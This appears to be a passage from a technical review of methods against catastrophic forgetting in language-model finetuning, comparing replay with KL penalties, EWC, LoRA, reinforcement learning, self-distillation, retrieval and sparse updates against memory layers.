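The first term is the usual interference. The second term always lowers the old loss, so it can outweigh a conflict between the gradients. The overlap between old and new activations stays as large as before.

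Marek and colleagues got the best results by penalising the KL divergence between the model's original and current predictions on old text. The penalty and its gradient are both zero before training starts, and the penalty resists change more strongly as the predictions drift.

Developers often lack a model's original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text token, it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data, such as a medical abstract and Python code. They then finetuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a chip-design language. With a KL penalty on the generated text, the model forgot almost nothing on three tests of general and scientific knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on another project's pretraining data. When they used the ordinary next-token loss on that other data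 instead, the model forgot more than it did without any replay, perhaps because it also had to learn unfamiliar text.

By default, they used one replay sequence for every four new ones, and the penalty also requires predictions from a frozen copy of the model. Replay can still save time, because it allowed a high learning rate with little forgetting. Without replay, a low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps. Lin and colleagues object that the amount of material to rehearse keeps growing as a model learns more. Generating the replay text avoids having to store that material, but the text still has to cover it.

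Replay also can't add capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of six million parameters on different amounts of English, then trained them on Spanish with KL penalties of different strengths. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot much of its English. With a strong penalty, the models that had trained longest on English failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. A memory layer adds capacity and separates updates, so it could complement replay.

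Replay probably protects rare facts poorly. If a fact comes up once in ten million tokens, a million tokens of replay have only about a 10% chance of including it. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by average loss and general knowledge tests, which would barely change if a model forgot rare facts. Sparse memory likely protects rare facts better than common ones, because the slots that store them are among those that other texts read least.

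### Weight penalties

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the old data with one importance score per weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), by analogy with the way brains stabilise connections that matter for earlier learning. After training on task A, the loss for a new task B becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

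where $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A. Its importance $F_i$, in the form given in *Continual Learning* (2020), is the average squared slope of the model's log probability for its own predictions $\hat y$ on the old data:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits how far important weights move, but it doesn't change which weights an input uses. If the new task's loss has gradient $g_i$ for a weight, the EWC penalty balances that gradient once the weight has moved by $|g_i|/(\lambda F_i)$, where $F_i$ is the weight's importance and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. For the same gradient, a weight with 100 times the importance therefore moves a hundredth as far.

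The penalty is an approximation of replay with the KL divergence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive the connection by expanding the divergence on old data around the old weights. The divergence and its slope are both zero there, so the leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac12\sum_i\sum_j F_{ij}\,\Delta_i\,\Delta_j$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved, and $F_{ij}$ are the entries of the Fisher information matrix. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, the full matrix would have $1.7\times10^{18}$ entries. EWC keeps only the 1.3 billion entries on the diagonal, plus a copy of the old weights. For the image networks in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 samples were enough for a stable estimate of the diagonal entries.

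Dropping the other entries treats the weights as independent, which they are not. Suppose an output depends on the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but EWC penalises both moves. If both rise by 1, EWC gives only half the penalty it should, because it adds $1^2+1^2=2$ while the true effect is proportional to $(1+1)^2=4$. This may be one reason why weight distances predict forgetting poorly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared several possible predictors in a small image network. Weight movement scaled by Fisher importance explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence from the original predictions explained 96%.

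EWC's scores resemble the background counts in sparse memory finetuning. For a token that reads slot $i$ with weight $s_i$, the gradient of the slot's value is $s_i g$. The importance of that value is then the share of old tokens that read the slot, multiplied by the average of $s_i^2 g^2$ over those tokens. The background count estimates only that share, so it leaves out how strongly tokens read the slot and how much the prediction depends on it. But the count needs no gradients and only one number per slot. For Lin and colleagues' table, that is about a million numbers, whereas EWC would store a billion.

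EWC makes important weights harder to move for every new text, regardless of its content, while the slot score also depends on how much the new batch reads each slot, and training freezes every slot that isn't selected. Like the background count, EWC barely protects parameters that matter only for a single rare fact. This does more harm in a dense model, because every new text can move those parameters.

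### New and reserved parameters

Another family of methods gives each task its own weights. Progressive networks, from 2016, add a new copy of the network for every task. The new copy can take the activations of the older ones as input, and the older weights stay frozen. PackNet, from 2018, keeps the network's size fixed. After each task, it removes the smallest weights, freezes the rest and reuses the freed space for the next task. If every task keeps half of the free weights, the fourth task ends up with a sixteenth of the network.

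Both methods can prevent forgetting completely if the system knows which task an input belongs to, because the old weights never change and old inputs never pass through the new ones. But a question to a language model usually comes without a task label. A memory layer doesn't need one because it selects slots based on the text itself. Its table also doesn't have to grow with each task.

Language model developers more often add new LoRA experts. Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *CP-MoE*, describe the dilemma this creates. If each task's experts are frozen afterwards, later tasks benefit little from them. If tasks share experts, new training overwrites them. Their compromise is a fixed set of shared experts and a temporary one. For each task, they briefly train the temporary expert on a small sample while everything else is frozen. They then score each of its parameters by how much its movement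 reduced the loss:

$$\omega_k = \sum_s -g_{s,k}\,\Delta\phi_{s,k}$$

where $g_{s,k}$ is the gradient at step $s$ and $\Delta\phi_{s,k}$ the resulting movement. A parameter with a gradient of −0.2 that rises by 0.01 contributes 0.002. They discard the temporary expert, and the scores determine how strongly to protect the matching parameters in the shared experts. EWC computes its scores after a task has already changed the model, while these are available before the shared experts change.

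### LoRA's mixed record

LoRA was a natural competitor for sparse memory finetuning because *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that it usually does both compared with full finetuning. Later results are less consistent. In *From Parameters to Data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), LoRA learned almost as much as full finetuning, scoring 54.3 against 54.7 on average over three models and three tasks (maths problems, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions). In a separate test that trained Qwen2.5-7B on general conversations, LoRA forgot less than full finetuning but still lost 11.1 points on MMLU.

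LoRA also forgot less than full finetuning in both comparisons with sparse memory finetuning. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more than full finetuning, but they used the same small learning rate for all methods, which may have been a poor choice for LoRA.

The interference formula explains why LoRA offers no reliable protection. LoRA adds a product $BA$ to a frozen matrix. At the start of training, $A$ is random and $B$ is zero, so the first step changes only $B$. If the new input has activations $a_n$ and error signal $\delta_n$, the output for an old input $a_o$ then changes by

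$$\Delta z_o = -\eta\,\bigl(Aa_o\cdot Aa_n\bigr)\,\delta_n$$

The overlap is now between compressed versions of the two inputs. A random compression to 64 numbers roughly preserves overlaps, so an overlap of 0.5 would typically end up between about 0.35 and 0.65. Later steps also train $A$, which may learn to respond mainly to the new material, but the loss doesn't reward ignoring old inputs. LoRA limits the kinds of change that are possible, and how much this protects old knowledge depends on whether the changes it still allows are harmful.

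### Reinforcement learning and self-distillation

Supervised finetuning trains a model on answers supplied in the data, while reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers and makes those with higher rewards more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to train Qwen2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings. At similar scores on the new task, the models trained with RL kept nearly all their performance on six unrelated tests, while those trained with supervised finetuning lost a lot.

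To find the cause, they compared four methods that differed in whether the answers came from the model itself and whether training also used wrong answers. Only the source of the answers mattered. Suppose a model phrases the right answer one way with a probability of 0.3 and another way with a probability of 0.1, and is wrong the rest of the time. Keeping only its right answers raises these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, from the original. Matching a dataset that always uses the second phrasing gives the same accuracy but a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.3.

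Training on a model's own answers makes the errors in the interference formula smaller, because the model already gives those words higher probabilities. The error signal for a word has a magnitude of 0.2 if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, and 0.99 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The overlap stays the same, but each training step causes less interference.

RL isn't essential for limiting forgetting. In a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the network's predictions least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a simulation with bell curves in which supervised training could forget less than RL when the original distribution had a single peak, but RL was more robust when it had several, as the distribution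 of a language model's answers probably does.

Luo and colleagues argue that these studies used tasks that were too easy to retain. Many of the datasets were years older than the models, so the models may have been pretrained on similar material. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five newer tasks in turn, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. With supervised finetuning, average accuracy was 62.8% right after training on each task and 40.3% after all five. With the best of four RL variants, it fell from 70.1% to 55.9%, a smaller loss but still considerable.

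They blame the data on which RL methods measure change. A common penalty keeps the model close to its earlier predictions on the *new* task, but forgetting depends on the *old* ones. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens and $D$ the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 200 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001, the reward can change by at most 0.1. They write that the penalty on the new task fails to prevent forgetting, which their own figures for this model only partly support. One RL variant lost 10.9 points without the penalty and 6.5 with it, though it also learned slightly less.

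RL has a more basic limit for factual knowledge, because it can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives. A model that assigns the right date or name a probability of one in a million would need about a million attempts to produce it once. RL therefore suits skills the model already partly has, while sparse memory finetuning has so far been tested mostly on new facts.

Self-distillation gets around this limit by first showing the model the new information. In Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, a frozen copy of the model answers questions with a document in its prompt, and the model then learns to give the same answers without the document. They store the result in new FFN channels:

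$$F'(x) = F(x) + D_s\bigl[(U_s x)\odot\operatorname{silu}(G_s x)\bigr]$$

Each update trains only the new matrices $D_s$, $U_s$ and $G_s$, which stay frozen during later updates. The method also replays earlier questions with new answers that the model generates.

After 50 factual updates in sequence, a 14-billion-parameter model kept 88.9% of the improvement that the facts had brought when they were in the prompt, compared with an average of 91.3% just after each update. It also kept 99.8% of its scores on other material. AlphaEdit, which calculates changes to existing weights, ended at 22.7% and 96.0% on the same two measures.

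Each fact required one new FFN channel per layer, or about 740,000 parameters. Sparse memory finetuning changed a similar number per fact (500 slots of 1,024 numbers each), but in a table of fixed size. Adding 50 channels widens an FFN by only about 0.4%, but at one channel per fact, the FFNs would double in width after roughly 14,000 facts.

The new channels are also dense, so every token passes through them. The gate $\operatorname{silu}(G_s x)$ can learn to stay near zero for unrelated text, and training on the model's own general answers encourages this. *Cortex* thus combines new parameters, self-distillation and replay. The researchers report that the new channels reduced forgetting even without replay, but they taught the model only 50 facts, too few to compare with the 1,000 that Lin and colleagues taught.

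### Retrieval

Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so it cannot overwrite what the model learned earlier. A search system stores documents outside the model, finds those that match a question and adds them to the prompt. Anyone can correct a fact by editing a document. Lin and colleagues call retrieval the natural choice today for the kind of facts they tested.

Retrieval requires a search and extra text for every question. In the *Cortex* experiments, 50 facts used 809 tokens, or about 16 each. At that rate a million facts would need 16 million tokens, so the system has to pick a few, and it can miss a document that is only indirectly relevant. Lin and colleagues doubt that retrieval would suit tasks such as coding and reasoning, where it is hard to tell which past experience would help.

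Text in the prompt can also interfere with other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added notes to a model's prompt on how to play a text game about household chores, the model kept only 86% of its normal score on unrelated tests. A good search system would leave such notes out, but the result shows that a model can perform worse even when its weights haven't changed.

### Do sparse updates need sparse activation?

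A dense model can also receive sparse updates if training changes only a few of its weights. In grafting, researchers finetune a model as usual and then copy a small set of the finetuned weights into the original model. With $\gamma_i = 1$ for the copied weights and 0 for the others, the grafted model has the weights

$$\bar\theta = \gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

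Panigrahi and colleagues developed the method in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). It looks for the smallest set of weights that still performs the new task about as well as the fully finetuned model. Lin and colleagues cite the paper's result that as little as 0.01% of the parameters can be enough. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, that would be 130,000, about as many as the model reads from Lin and colleagues' memory table for a single token.

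But the small number alone doesn't protect old knowledge. Let $M$ be the set of weights that train, and let $g_o$ and $g_n$ be the gradients of the old and new examples. A plain gradient step lowers the new loss by $\eta\sum_{j\in M} g_{n,j}^2$. The rise in the old loss for each unit of improvement on the new example is then

$$\frac{-\sum_{j\in M} g_{o,j}\,g_{n,j}}{\sum_{j\in M} g_{n,j}^2}$$

Picking the weights at random shrinks both sums by about the same factor, so their ratio stays about the same. The model forgets less per step but also learns less, and by the time it has caught up on the new task, it has forgotten just as much.

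Choosing which weights to train can lower the ratio. Suppose two weights each have a gradient of 0.2 for the new example, and gradients of −0.1 and −0.01 for the old one. Training both gives a ratio of 0.022/0.08, or 0.28. Training only the second weight, which affects the old example less, gives 0.002/0.04, or 0.05.

Luo and colleagues tested this difference in their RL experiments. After each task, they identified the weights that had moved most, assuming these mattered most to that task, and penalised later changes to them. Average accuracy over the five tasks fell by 2.4 points with the penalty and 14.1 without it. When they protected the same number of randomly chosen weights instead, it fell by 13.1 points, so nearly all the benefit came from the choice of weights.

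Updates can also appear sparse when they aren't. Earlier work credited RL's low forgetting to the small share of weights it changes, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to rounding in the BF16 number format. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest test of deliberately sparse updates in a large dense model, training only a tenth of the attention heads (79 of 784 in Qwen2.5-7B). They first trained the whole model for 20 steps on 100 examples, then picked the heads whose weights had changed most in distribution. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the score was 56.2 after training these heads, slightly better than the 54.7 after full finetuning, and 46.6 after training randomly chosen heads.

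The selected heads also caused less forgetting when Qwen2.5-7B trained on general conversations:

| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 88.1% |
| Selected attention heads | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| LoRA | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| Full finetuning | 56.3% | 61.9% |

The model still lost 6.8 points on MMLU. The study doesn't report how much each method learned from the conversations, so part of the difference may come from weaker learning. It also doesn't report forgetting for random heads.

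This method selects heads that matter to the new task without accounting for how much the old tasks use them, which is the same flaw as ranking memory slots by raw read counts. Some of the selected heads were active across all the tasks the researchers examined. A background score could keep training away from those heads, much as it does for memory slots.

Even a perfect score for choosing which weights to update would find fewer safe choices in a dense model. Every old text uses every head and every FFN weight, so nearly all of these weights have a nonzero gradient on old text. Yang and colleagues froze the weights with conflicting gradients, which requires gradients for everything the model should keep. Sparse updates can therefore reduce forgetting without sparse activation, provided someone knows which weights the old knowledge depends on. Sparse activation makes those weights much easier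 to find, because it is enough to count which slots the model reads for each text.
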